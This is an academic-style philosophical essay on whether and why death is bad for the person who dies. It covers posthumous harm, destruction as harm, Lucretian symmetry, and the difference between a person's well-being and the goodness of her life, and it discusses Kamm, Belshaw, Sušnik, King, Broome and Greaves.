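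Even Bradley, who thinks the dead are worse off during the years they miss, can say that death affects how Ana fares in those years and the slander does not. Her well-being is zero in the year of the slander, and it would have been zero that year even if the rival had kept quiet.

Desire theorists have more to explain, because people want things to happen after they die. Mark Overvold suggested excluding desires for events that could occur at a time when the person does not exist. Ana's desire to finish the novel herself still counts, but her desire for a spotless posthumous reputation does not. Her death can therefore frustrate a desire that counts, while the slander cannot. Overvold chose this restriction partly because he found posthumous benefit hard to believe in, so it is not an independent argument against posthumous benefit. But it does show that a desire theory can treat death as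 a harm without treating posthumous slander as one.

Objective list theorists may also have to choose. Heathwood imagines that the actor Christopher Walken dies believing that Quentin Tarantino will win an Oscar next year, and Tarantino loses. If false belief is on the list of bad things, Tarantino's loss adds a bad thing to Walken's life. Few people will think this makes Walken worse off, and a list theorist who agrees can restrict the list and still claim that a longer life would have brought Walken more knowledge.

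The strongest argument that posthumous harm is possible comes from morality. Suppose a man asks to be cremated, but his relatives bury him. Most people would think the relatives wronged him, and the most familiar way to wrong someone is to harm them. But burying him may have been wrong because it broke a promise or violated his rights. Partridge held that people can wrong the dead without harming them. Some philosophers doubt this too, because they think people can wrong someone only while that person exists.

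If Partridge is right, Ana's friends have good reason to defend her name against the rival in the argument about her early novels, but the 250 she lost by dying stays the same whether or not they succeed.

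## Whether being destroyed is itself a harm

Slander can damage Ana's reputation, and a careless colleague can damage her manuscript, but death affects Ana herself, because it ends the body and mind on which her internal well-being depends. The harm of death may therefore simply be her destruction, rather than the loss of the years she misses or the projects she leaves behind.

### An adverse change, or a good change prevented

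Christopher Belshaw, in *Harm, Change, and Time* (2012), holds that something harms a person only if it changes them intrinsically for the worse or prevents an intrinsic change that would have been good for them. A change in how they are related to other things never harms them by itself. So, leaving aside what Belshaw calls contrived cases, undiscovered betrayal does not harm the living and slander does not harm the dead. He thinks death does harm people, because it brings about an adverse internal change.

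As Ana dies, her heart stops and her brain runs short of oxygen, but these changes would have mattered little if she had recovered. Her death also means that she stops existing, and it is doubtful whether this is a change *in* her. When a green banana turns yellow, the same banana exists before and after the change, but Ana has no later state to compare with her last one.

Belshaw could reply that ceasing to exist is the most radical change there is, but he would still need to explain what makes it *adverse*. As the war example showed, the same death would have been good for Ana if her future had been bad enough.

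In a painless death, the second half of Belshaw's definition seems to explain most of the harm. If Ana had lived, many good things would have happened in her body and mind, and her death prevented them. This explanation is close to the deprivation account. It also excludes posthumous slander, which prevents no change in Ana. But "change" has to be read broadly. Otto enjoys his garden and would have gone on enjoying it just as much. He might never have changed for the better, yet he still loses something by dying.

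Belshaw's review of Frances Kamm's *Almost Over* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* supports this reading. He writes that death is bad only if it takes away a good life, which implies that being destroyed is not enough to make death bad. He also requires that the victim already want the future goods, so he denies that death is bad for an embryo, a cat, or a patient whose Alzheimer's disease has destroyed the capacities that make someone a person. This requirement brings back a problem for the projects view, which is the case of the depressed woman who wants nothing now but would soon have recovered.

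In the podcast *Mortality Matters*, Turnberg describes a view he calls "destructivism". He compares death to a coma caused by a stroke and says both harm people through the loss of welfare at the time they occur. If he means the welfare a person has at that moment, Ana loses only the value of her dream. If he means all the welfare she would otherwise have had, the size of the loss again depends on the next forty years.

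### Kamm's man in limbo

Kamm thinks that deprivation is only part of what makes death bad. Burri (2024), reviewing *Almost Over* in *Mind*, lists four kinds of factor in her account:

- **Deprivation:** death costs a person good life they would have had.
- **What the person will have had:** a death is worse if the life before it contained less good. Kamm thinks it is worse to die at 20 and miss five good years than to die at 50 and miss twenty.
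- **"Alloverism":** death puts an end to a person's existence and conscious experience.
- **"Insultism":** death is worse because of certain "insult factors", such as taking away something the person already had.

Burri doubts that the second factor measures how bad a *death* is. The 20-year-old has had fewer good years than the 50-year-old, but that may show only that his life is worse than hers.

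Alloverism is the closest of the four to the idea that destruction is itself a harm. Kamm supports it with the case of Limbo Man, who wants to put off the end of his existence as long as possible. Suppose he has one good year left. He can live it now and then die, or he can spend a hundred years in a coma, wake up, live the same year and die. He gets the same amount of good life either way, but he prefers the coma. If his preference is reasonable, his life being over seems bad in some way apart from the good life he misses.

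Belshaw replies first that the deprivation account compares deaths only when other things are equal, so it need not treat Limbo Man's two options as equally bad. This protects the account but does not explain why the later death might be better. Belshaw also argues that Limbo Man is mistaken, because it would be better to live his last year in familiar surroundings than in an alien future. To remove that disadvantage, Belshaw imagines that all activity on Earth stops for a century. Limbo Man then gets a year exactly like the one he could have had immediately, and nobody can detect the delay. Belshaw sees no reason to want such a delay.

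The second reply is persuasive. Part of the appeal of limbo is probably the hope that someone will discover a cure in the meantime, and no one can discover one if the whole world stops. Limbo Man may still dread the end and want to postpone it, as people postpone a visit to the dentist. But postponing the visit does not make the drilling less painful, and Limbo Man will be dead for ever whichever option he chooses.

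It also matters whether Alloverism is about the end of a person's existence or the end of their conscious life. Nagel's example of a coma from which the person never wakes postpones the end of their existence, but not the end of their conscious life. If he is right that almost nobody would care about the delay, Alloverism is more plausible as a claim about conscious life.

A more general problem is that everyone dies. If Ana had not died at 40, she would have died at 80, so she would have been destroyed either way. If being destroyed is equally bad whenever it happens, it cannot explain why dying at 40 was worse for her than dying at 80. At most, it explains why being mortal is bad. This is a problem for views that rely on destruction alone, but not for Kamm, who uses other factors to explain why early deaths are worse.

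### The time before birth

Lucretius thought that the time after death will be like the time before birth, which few people find grim. If the two periods are alike in every relevant respect, it is irrational to object to one and not the other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several versions of this argument. Deprivation theorists can accept the version that claims only that being dead is not a bad condition. A more troublesome version concerns the length of life, since a life can be longer by ending later or by beginning earlier. If Ana's death is bad for her because she would have had more good years by dying later, it seems her late birth could be bad for her in the same way.

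Those who think destruction is a harm can easily distinguish the time after death from the time before a person exists. Both lack good life, but only the time after death follows the destruction of a person. Kamm develops this contrast with her insult factors. Unlike not yet existing, death happens to someone who already exists, takes away the life they had, and ends all hope of a good future.

Nagel replies that anyone born much earlier would have been someone else, an argument that does not depend on whether being destroyed is itself a harm. He makes a small exception for premature birth, and adds that one person's possible lives can branch from a common beginning but cannot start from different beginnings and then converge. On this view, Ana's death deprives her of life, but not having been born earlier does not.

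Frozen embryos make this answer less secure. Suppose Ana developed from an embryo that a clinic had kept frozen for thirty years. The clinic could presumably have thawed it after one year, and then it seems Ana herself would have been born 29 years earlier. According to the encyclopedia, Nagel later acknowledged that his reply relies on questionable assumptions about people's origins.

Frederik Kaufman responds that the example shows only that a human *organism* could have begun earlier. He thinks that a person is distinct from the organism and lasts only as long as their mental life is continuous. He also thinks that the time when a particular consciousness emerges is essential to that person. People who think we are animals will reject this. Others may accept that thawing the embryo much earlier would have produced a different person, but doubt that thawing it a week earlier would have.

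The deprivation account has the awkward implication that being born late can be as bad for a person as dying early, if she could have been born earlier. Suppose a clerical error delays Ana's birth by ten years without changing the date of her death, and each missing year would have been worth 10 to her. She loses 100, the same amount she would lose by dying ten equally good years too soon. Tisi (2023), in *Against Brueckner and Fisher's solution to the Lucretian Symmetry Argument*, accepts that nonexistence before birth can be bad for people who could have existed earlier, and argues that Anthony Brueckner and John Martin Fischer can avoid this conclusion only by assuming that earlier existence is impossible.

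A deprivation theorist could accept it too. As the encyclopedia points out, people care how much life they have behind them. Most people who were going to die tomorrow would rather have had a thousand glorious years than fifty. They may still mind losing future years more, because they generally prefer good things to be in the future and can make plans only for the future. That would explain why people have different attitudes to two losses of the same size.

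If losing the last ten years of her life is worse for Ana than losing the first ten, the reason cannot be that she is destroyed an extra time, because she dies once in either case. The destruction view does explain why people think of death as something that *happened to* Ana, whereas the clerical error happened before anyone recognisably her existed.

### Bad by nature and bad for its own sake

When people say that death is "bad in itself", they may mean that its badness comes from its own nature, or that it makes sense to object to it for its own sake. Christine Korsgaard distinguished these ideas in 1983. The first is about what makes something good or bad. A thing's value is intrinsic if it depends only on what the thing is like in itself, and extrinsic if it depends on its relations to other things. The second is about how it makes sense to care about something. A thing's value is final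 if it is worth caring about for its own sake, and instrumental if it matters only for the sake of something else.

A collector may treasure a stamp for its own sake because it is the last of its kind. The stamp's value is then final, but it is also extrinsic, because the stamp's rarity depends on what happened to the other stamps.

Rubio combines these distinctions to classify accounts of why death is bad.

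| What makes death bad? | Bad only for the sake of something else | Bad for its own sake |
|---|---|---|
| Its own nature | Death is a means to something bad because of what it is like in itself | Being destroyed is bad, whatever else is true |
| Its relation to other things | Death matters only because it prevents good life | Death is worth objecting to for its own sake because it prevents good life |

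On the usual deprivation account, death is extrinsically and instrumentally bad. In *Reconciling the Deprivation Account with the Final Badness of Death*, Garcia and Braun (2022) agree that death is extrinsically bad but argue that it is also *finally* bad (bad for its own sake) if and because it deprives the person of good things.

Garcia and Braun appeal to how people feel about death. They suspect that people's aversion to death is more like their attitude to falling in love, which they value for its own sake, than their attitude to winning the lottery, which they value for what they can do with the money. They also borrow an example from Kagan, who thinks that skill in cooking can be worth valuing for its own sake because it is so useful. A paper clip is useful too, but its uses are not important enough to make it valuable in that way. Similarly, Garcia and Braun think the deprivation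 death involves is important enough to make death bad for its own sake, unlike the deprivation caused by a cancelled baseball match.

One objection is that something cannot have final value if its value derives from the value of other things. Garcia and Braun reply that this confuses two meanings of "final". They mean only that the thing is worth caring about for its own sake, not that it comes last in a chain of explanations. This reply seems right, but it is harder to say what the final badness adds. Suppose Ana's death deprives her of 250 and is also bad for its own sake. If her total loss is then greater than 250, Garcia and Braun need to say by how much, without counting the lost years twice. If it isn't, their claim is about which attitude to death is appropriate, and Ana loses exactly what she loses on the ordinary deprivation account.

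#### Rubio's objections

Rubio rejects all four kinds of account. He uses his village case against the view that death is only instrumentally bad. He challenges the view that death is bad by its own nature with a test for whether something has a property intrinsically. Roughly, the thing must be able to have the property even if nothing else exists, and whatever explains its having the property must also be able to hold even if nothing else exists.

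Rubio argues that the badness of death fails this test. Death is the later boundary of a life and birth is the earlier one. If death is a harm and birth is not, the harm depends partly on which boundary comes later, and so on the direction of time. On one theory he discusses, time has a direction partly because the universe began in a state of low entropy (very roughly, a highly ordered state). A death that existed alone would not come with these facts about the universe. Without them, Rubio thinks, a life would have two ends, neither worse than the other.

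This argument may exclude too much. A film of someone's muscles wasting away would look like a recovery if played backwards, so whether muscles are wasting or recovering also depends on the direction of time. Yet wasting is clearly bodily damage, so something can fail Rubio's test and still harm a person's body. The argument may show that death is not intrinsically bad in his strict sense, but not that the harm lies outside Ana.

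Rubio's first objection to the view that death is extrinsically but finally bad is that some deaths seem much worse than others. This is puzzling if death is bad for its own sake, because deaths do not vary in length or intensity as pains do. Garcia and Braun can give a good answer. If death is finally bad because it deprives people of good things, it can be worse when it deprives them of more.

Rubio's other objection is that the view implies strange claims, such as that someone's death would not be harmful if the universe had begun with much higher entropy. But many ordinary harms depend on remote conditions. House fires would not harm anyone if the early universe had been so different that there were no houses. Rubio admits that neither objection is conclusive, though he thinks answering both would leave the view with little to explain.

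### Destroyed for a moment

The philosopher David Benatar holds that death is bad partly because it annihilates the person who dies, as well as depriving them of good things. McClure argues against this with two cases. In one, a person's well-being would be the same whether or not death destroyed them. In the other, a person dies for only an instant and then goes on living a good life. McClure thinks annihilation does not seem bad for the person in either case.

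He offers another explanation of why annihilation seems bad. Destroying Picasso's *Guernica* would be bad because it would prevent all the good things that depend on the painting's existence. Similarly, annihilation guarantees that Ana will have no better future, but missing that future is what makes her death bad.

Benatar could dispute the first case, since some people think dying would be worse for Ana than surviving for forty years that would be worth nothing to her. The comparison with the painting is not decisive either. Many people would regret the destruction of *Guernica* even if it were sealed in a vault that nobody would ever open, but they may be thinking of the painting's value rather than anyone's well-being.

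Momentary death is a harder case. Suppose the Disassembler-Reassembler takes a commuter to and from work each day, and each trip really ends his existence and then restores it. If each destruction is worth −50 to him, he loses 25,000 over 250 working days, a hundred times what Ana loses by dying. Yet he lives a normal life with an unusually short commute.

A defender could say that each destruction does much less harm, but then that harm would explain very little of what is bad about Ana's death. They could also count only *permanent* destruction as a harm. But then, as with Carl and Dev, whether a trip harms the commuter would depend on what happens afterwards, not on his condition when the machine takes him apart.

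### Deaths that spare only misery

If destruction is always a harm, death must be bad in one respect even for someone whose future holds only suffering. Stephan Blatti accepts a similar conclusion in *Death's Distinctive Harm*. He accepts the deprivation account but argues that death also harms people by restricting their autonomy, roughly their ability to direct their own lives. He thinks this harm is a necessary part of death, so it affects even people who die by rational suicide or justified euthanasia. He also thinks people suffer it before they die, so the harm has a living victim.

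A death can be bad in one respect and good overall. Amputating a leg can save a patient's life, but losing the leg is still bad. Similarly, a woman who chooses to die may regret that she will never make another decision.

But death may not always restrict autonomy. If the woman would have spent her last months too ill to decide anything, it is hard to say which choices her death takes from her. If she would have been able to make decisions, losing that ability seems to be a deprivation that the ordinary account already counts. Dating the harm before death also raises the same problem as Pitcher's view, since nothing yet restricts her when she is supposed to suffer it. A newborn has hardly any autonomy to restrict, so some deaths that seem very bad may not involve the harm Blatti describes.

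Most people in incurable pain would die before long anyway, so euthanasia only brings their destruction forward. A clearer test is someone who would otherwise live forever in constant agony, because ending that person's existence adds a destruction that would never have happened. If destruction is itself a harm, being released is in some way bad for this person, but it is very difficult to say how. The harm cannot be the loss of a good future, since there was none to lose. Garcia and Braun avoid this problem because they think death is bad for its own sake only when it deprives people of good things.

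A defender of the destruction view might still argue that if Ana would rather live through her forty worthless years than die, this may be because being destroyed is slightly bad for her. But she may also be hoping that the years will turn out better than predicted, and it is hard to put that hope aside just because the example stipulates that they won't. Even if she kept her preference after giving up that hope, it would show only that avoiding destruction can decide between options that are otherwise equally good for her. The commuter's case makes it hard to give destruction much more weight than that.

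## Bad for the life but not for the person

If destruction matters so little, and nothing else about death makes Ana's internal well-being lower than it would have been, one could accept that her death does not harm her but hold that it is bad for her life. Her life lasted only forty years and would have been better if it had gone on. On this view, people are right that Ana's death was bad, and their only mistake is thinking that it was bad for her.

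### What the two sides are judging

Rosenbaum holds that Epicurus and his critics may not be contradicting each other, because they are judging different things. As Sušnik reports the argument, Epicureans judge the state of being dead, while their opponents judge the fact that a person died at a particular time. Someone can find nothing wrong with Ana's being dead and still think it terrible that she died at 40.

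Sušnik applies this to Fred Feldman, who wrote that death is bad for people "because of what it does to him or her". Feldman starts the passage by discussing *being dead* and then switches to *death*. Being dead can hardly do anything to someone who no longer exists, and it is hard to see how dying, an event at the very end of a life, could affect the decades before it. That leaves the fact that the person dies. Sušnik adds that Feldman calls death eternally bad for the person who dies, which makes more sense if "death" means a fact rather than a state or an event, since philosophers usually take facts to be timeless.

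The distinction helps to explain why the two sides often fail to address each other's claims, but it does little to support Epicurus's position. If he showed only that being dead is not a bad state, then, as Feldman says, he told his opponents nothing new.

Rosenbaum therefore also challenges his opponents to explain how a fact that has no connection with a person's states could be good or bad for that person. This is a fair demand about posthumous gossip. It is less clear that Ana's dying at 40 has no connection with her states, because it determines how many years of them she has.

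### From the fact to the life

Sušnik combines Rosenbaum's distinction with Kagan's, on which a person is a body and a mind but a life is something like a sequence of events or facts. That Ana died at 40 is one of the facts that make up her life, so it can make her life worse. He then accepts two claims:

1. The fact that someone dies at a particular time is good or bad for that person's life.
2. Being dead is neither good nor bad for the person.

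These claims are consistent, but they leave out the claim that matters most to deprivation theorists, that the *fact* is bad for the *person*. Sušnik thinks that anyone who adds this claim needs to argue for it, particularly if the fact makes no difference to the person's body or mind.

Sušnik calls a better life a more "choiceworthy" one. Close relationships, knowledge and achievements can make a life more choiceworthy, and so can its shape and length. Kagan seems to treat the quality of a life as part of the subject of well-being, but Sušnik does not. For him, a life can be choiceworthy without being good for the person who lives it.

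Sušnik illustrates this with Richard Taylor's version of the myth of Sisyphus. The gods condemn Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill forever, but they also give him a desire to roll stones, so he enjoys it more than anything else. Sušnik thinks that Sisyphus is doing well but that his life is bad because it contains only one pointless activity. The gods benefited him by giving him this desire, and the pointlessness does not affect him.

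Sušnik can accept many of the judgements that Epicurus's critics rely on. He can agree that betrayal is bad and say that it makes the betrayed man's life worse. Fischer gives the example of a daughter who dies abroad five minutes before her parent. Sušnik says that her death made the daughter's own life worse and concerned her parent more than anyone else, but was not bad for the parent. He also agrees with Nagel that a brain injury can harm a contented victim, because it changes the victim's body and mind.

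Sušnik has more difficulty with a fatal disease that has no symptoms and will kill someone painlessly in her sleep many years early. He says that the disease harms her because it changes her body. But the disease is so serious because it will kill her. If dying early is not bad for her, the disease harms her only as much as any other damaged tissue she never notices, and curing it would do her about as much good as removing a painless cyst.

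### The greatest possible pleasure, for thirty years

Sušnik tries to distinguish what is bad for a person from what is bad for her life by imagining a woman who dies at thirty, after a life at the limit of human pleasure. He thinks a longer life would have been more valuable, but doubts that she herself would have been better off.

Suppose the limit is +10 a year. By thirty she has had a total of 300, and she would have had 600 if she had lived to sixty at the same level. "She would have been better off" could mean that her level would have been higher at some time during her first thirty years, which is false. It could also mean that she would have got more of what is good for her, which is true if pleasure is good for her. Sušnik has to assume that only the first meaning matters. The case illustrates that assumption but gives little reason to accept it.

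The assumption is harder to accept when we consider the years she would have gained. If a doctor cured her at 29 and she had another thirty years of bliss, Sušnik would have to say that the cure improved her life without making her better off. Yet at 45 she would be enjoying as much pleasure as a person can, and only because the doctor cured her.

### Two architects

Rosenbaum and Sušnik disagree about two things. Rosenbaum assumes that anything valuable is valuable for some particular person. So if an early death is bad for the story of Ana's life, it is also bad for Ana. But he doubts that people care much about this kind of badness, since hardly anyone would endure intense pain just to avoid losses after death.

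Sušnik denies that what is bad for a life must be bad for the person, but he thinks people care about it a great deal. To show this, he describes two lives and asks which the reader would choose:

- **The first architect** becomes famous for a new bridge. A week after the architect's death, a design flaw makes the bridge collapse, and the architect becomes known as the most incompetent in the country's history.
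- **The second architect** designs a bridge that nobody notices at the time. Ten years after dying, this architect becomes known as the most inventive in the country's history.

Sušnik believes that most people would choose the second life, although the first architect enjoys fame while alive and the second gets nothing from it. He thinks this may be because people sometimes care about their lives more than about themselves. They already risk their well-being for other things when they smoke, take up dangerous sports or help a stranger, and they might also give up some well-being to have a more choiceworthy life. If so, people can have good reason to care about dying early even if it would not be bad for them.

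The choice is a flawed test because the first architect's bridge fell down, so readers may be thinking about the people on it or about the difference between good and bad work. In a better pair of cases, both bridges would be equally sound, and only what the public comes to believe would differ. Some people would still prefer the posthumous fame, but probably fewer.

Even then, the preference would not show whether fame after death is good for the architect or only for the architect's life. Sušnik admits that such fame might be good for the person. The choice also does not refute Rosenbaum, who was talking about intense pain. The second architect gives up some applause, and someone willing to do that might still refuse to endure a year of agony for a statue.

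### When more well-being makes a life worse

Owen King separates well-being from the goodness of a life in a different way. If two possible lives are alike except during one period, when the person is better off in the first, nearly everyone assumes that the first life must be better as a whole. In King's example, Elliot drives to his daughter's football match. In the first life he arrives in time to see her score, and in the second he is stuck in traffic. The first life seems slightly better.

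Someone can believe that, other things being equal, more well-being always makes a life a little better without believing that a life's value is the total of the well-being in it. They might, for example, give extra weight to the last years. King thinks more well-being can make a life worse. In the case of Frances, a painter of poverty, King thinks a comfortable year at home would have suited her life less well than a miserable one.

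In King's other case, Wade stops to help a stranded motorist change a tyre and drives away feeling pleased. Years later he learns that a neighbour has abused his son, but he never realises that the neighbour is the motorist. In an otherwise identical life, a butterfly hits Wade's windscreen, so he doesn't notice the motorist and drives on. Wade is briefly better off in the life where he helps, but King thinks that life may be worse as a whole, because what happened later taints the earlier kindness. As evidence, he says that Wade would regret the episode if he knew who the motorist was.

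Wade probably would regret it, though it is not obvious that he should. Changing the tyre did not lead to the abuse, and a friend might tell him that he had only helped someone who needed it. The Frances case is more persuasive because the hardship is intelligibly connected to her work.

Both cases also depend on denying that later events can affect how well off someone was earlier. Otherwise one could say that the abuse made it true all along that Wade gained nothing by stopping. King finds this implausible because it would then be impossible to assess how well off someone is at the time. If someone asks how your day was, "We'll see in a few months" is not a sensible answer. He acknowledges that this will not convince people who already think later events matter in this way, and tells them only that if later events do not, the common assumption is false.

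King compares well-being in a life to sugar in a cake. A cake needs sugar, and sugar can be good by itself, but a cake that merely delivers sugar is not especially good. This fits the view that a life can go badly while the person living it is doing well. But King holds that well-being at a time and the goodness of a whole life are both parts of the person's own good. If he is right, showing that death makes Ana's life worse also shows that death is bad for her. So his argument supports the first half of Sušnik's position and counts against the second.

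### How people rate lives that end early

King's cases vary the quality of the years but not the length of the life. Psychologists have tested whether people think extra years can make a life less good. In *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001) ran three studies of how a life's ending affects people's judgments of it. Participants rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly as better than one that continued with some mildly pleasant years. The researchers named this the "James Dean Effect", after the film star who died at 24.

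The reverse happened with terrible lives, which participants rated as more desirable with some moderately bad years added at the end. The researchers called this the "Alexander Solzhenitsyn Effect", after the Russian novelist who survived the Soviet labour camps.

Neither result fits the idea that people add up the good and bad years. The invented figures below illustrate how the ratings differ from a sum.

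| Life | Sum | Average per year | Which of the pair did participants prefer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wonderful: 30 years at +10 | 300 | 10 | This one |
| The same, then 5 years at +3 | 315 | 9 | |
| Terrible: 30 years at −10 | −300 | −10 | |
| The same, then 5 years at −3 | −315 | −9 | This one |

In both pairs, participants preferred the life with the lower sum and the higher average. But averaging alone doesn't explain their judgments. The effects were weaker when the milder years came in the middle of a life than when they came at the end, even though the average was the same. The researchers concluded that people give the ending especially heavy weight. Across the studies, participants also neglected how long the lives lasted.

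These ratings do not establish what is good for the person. Suppose a woman has had thirty wonderful years and can either die tonight or live five more mildly pleasant years. Hardly anyone would advise her to die tonight for her own sake. Nor would it be kind to give a man who has had thirty terrible years five more that are moderately bad, with nothing better to follow. Participants may have been judging the lives as stories, or they may have been bad at taking length into account.

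Someone who accepts Sušnik's view could say that we should expect these results if people judge lives and persons by different standards. But the results also raise a problem for his view. Sušnik agrees with David Benatar that a longer life is better than a shorter one, other things being equal, and he needs this to explain why dying early is bad for a life. If people largely ignore length when they rate lives, their horror at a death like Ana's seems to come from thinking about the forty years she would have had, and probably not from rating her life.

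### Whether the loss stays with the life

Feldman rejects the separation between life and person. He imagines a boy who dies during minor surgery and would otherwise have lived another fifty years. Feldman argues that the boy's death is bad for him because his whole life is less valuable *for him* than it would have been. McMahan, in his *Foreword* to the collection *Saving People from the Harm of Death*, calls this reasoning the "Life Comparative Account". It moves from the claim that someone had the less good of two possible lives to the claim that her death was bad for her.

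The boy's life would have been more valuable if he had lived, but Sušnik thinks that it does not follow that the boy would have been better off, and that this inference needs defending.

We can defend the view that death harms the person by asking what makes the longer life better. The betrayed man lacks the loyalty of other people, which is not a state of his body or mind, so it makes some sense to say that his life is worse but he is not. The boy misses fifty years of pleasures, friendships and interests. Pleasures, at least, are good for the person who has them on almost every theory of well-being, including Kagan's. If they make a life better *because* they are good for the person, it is odd to say that missing out on more of them is not bad for him. The distinction between a person and a life therefore fits betrayal much better than it fits death.

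Sušnik can reply that the boy is never at a lower level of well-being than he would have been. That is true, but Sušnik would again be assuming that being worse off means being worse off at some time. Without that assumption, the distinction between persons and lives does not show that the boy loses nothing.

The word "choiceworthy" causes a related difficulty. Ana might have reason to choose a longer life because she could write books that help other people. That reason has nothing to do with her own well-being. But she might also have reason to choose it for her own sake, because she would enjoy it. If a longer life is more choiceworthy in this second way, it is hard to see how it differs from a life that is better for her. If it is choiceworthy only in the first way, the view leaves out most of what people think is bad about dying young.

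Another difficulty is whether staying alive benefits a person. In *The Badness of Death and the Goodness of Life*, Broome treats what harm death does you and what good living does you as the same question. On McMahan's fallback position they are different questions, because living on can be good for someone even if dying is not bad for them. But Sušnik says that his Epicurean can deny that the boy would have been better off if he had lived. Counterintuitively, this means that if the surgeons had saved him, they would have improved his biography but done nothing for him.

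Someone who escapes a year of agony by dying is a problem for Sušnik's position, as she is for the matching-lives argument, because the position implies that her death benefits only her life, not her. But if avoiding that year can be for her sake, missing a year of pleasure by dying can be a loss to her.

#### Fearing for oneself

People who are afraid of dying are usually afraid for themselves. A woman waiting for biopsy results may worry about her unfinished work and her children, both of which Sušnik mentions as reasons to care about an early death. She may also want to be alive next spring. It would be strange to tell her that she fears a defect in the sequence of facts that makes up her life.

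Suppose a woman could choose between dying now, at the height of a distinguished career, and living another thirty pleasant years in which she does nothing of note and becomes slightly ridiculous. She might think that the first life makes a better story and still want the second, because she would be alive to enjoy those thirty years. If she cared only about her biography, she would have no reason to want the second life.

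Sušnik reasonably sets the fear of death aside as a separate question, since people can fear things that are not bad for them, such as harmless spiders. A defender of his view could say that evolution gave people a strong aversion to dying, and that they then look for a harm to justify it. But this would explain away people's fear for themselves without showing that the fear had really been about their lives. Mourners raise the same problem, because Ana's friends pity *her*, and most of them would not accept pity for her biography as a substitute.

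### Asking only which is better

John Broome and Hilary Greaves suggest avoiding some of these disputes by asking which of two outcomes is better instead of whether death is bad. In *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, Broome (1993) argues that anything we can say using "good" we can also say using "better than". Similarly, "the Mississippi is wide" means roughly that it is wider than a typical river. But "an electron has no width" means more than that nothing is narrower, because width has an absolute zero. Broome thinks that goodness, in the sense that matters for ethics, has no such zero.

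If Broome is right, "Is it terrible to die at 82?" is almost an empty question. Dying at 82 is worse than dying at 84 and better than dying at 81, and there is nothing important to add to that comparison. When Nagel concludes that a bad end may be in store for everyone, Broome replies that this end is worse than living longer and better than dying sooner.

Broome also thinks Nagel made the case against Epicurus too complicated by relying on betrayal and broken promises. Suppose you win a lottery, but because of a computer fault you never find out and never get the prize. If the money would have given you pleasure, even a hedonist should say the fault was bad for you, since you would have been better off without it. Death is bad for people in the same way. Broome takes more seriously Epicurus's other argument, about when the harm could occur, but the 1993 paper leaves it unanswered. *What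 is your life worth?* (Broome 2008) gives the atemporalist answer.

Greaves (2015), in *'Overlapping consensus' on deaths early in life*, is interested in how health services should set priorities. Talk of "badness" can be unhelpful for this purpose, Greaves remarks, because planners need to compare whole states of affairs. They may even have to compare a world in which someone dies at a certain age with one in which that person was never conceived.

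One theory Greaves describes ranks these outcomes by adding up the well-being in a life and subtracting a fixed amount, the "critical level". If each year is worth 10 and the critical level is 100, a life that ends at five contributes 50 − 100, or −50, so on this theory it would have been better not to conceive the child. A life that ends at forty contributes 300. Planners who accept this ranking need not decide whether dying at five is bad for the child. Greaves adds that people with different moral theories might agree on a ranking for different reasons, though she is not confident that they would.

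This approach removes the need to find a point at which death becomes bad *absolutely*, and it shows why the lack of any unpleasant experience is a poor reason to call death harmless. But "better" can mean better for Ana, better as a life, or better overall, and Sušnik can accept that a longer life would have been better in the last two senses while denying that it would have been better for Ana. When Broome says that death is worse *for you* than living on, he takes Feldman's side on this disputed point. Asking only which outcome is better overall doesn't settle whether death was worse for Ana.

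Greaves and Cusbert (2021), in *Comparing existence and non-existence*, suggest treating claims about what is better for a person as comparisons between possible lives. On that approach, saying that living to 80 would have been better for Ana already compares two lives, so no further argument is needed to get from which life is better to what is better for her. Sušnik could still ask whether the comparison measures what is good for her or only what makes a life worth choosing. That question matters to Ana's friends, who want to know whether she herself lost anything, even if a hospital may never need to answer it when setting its budget.
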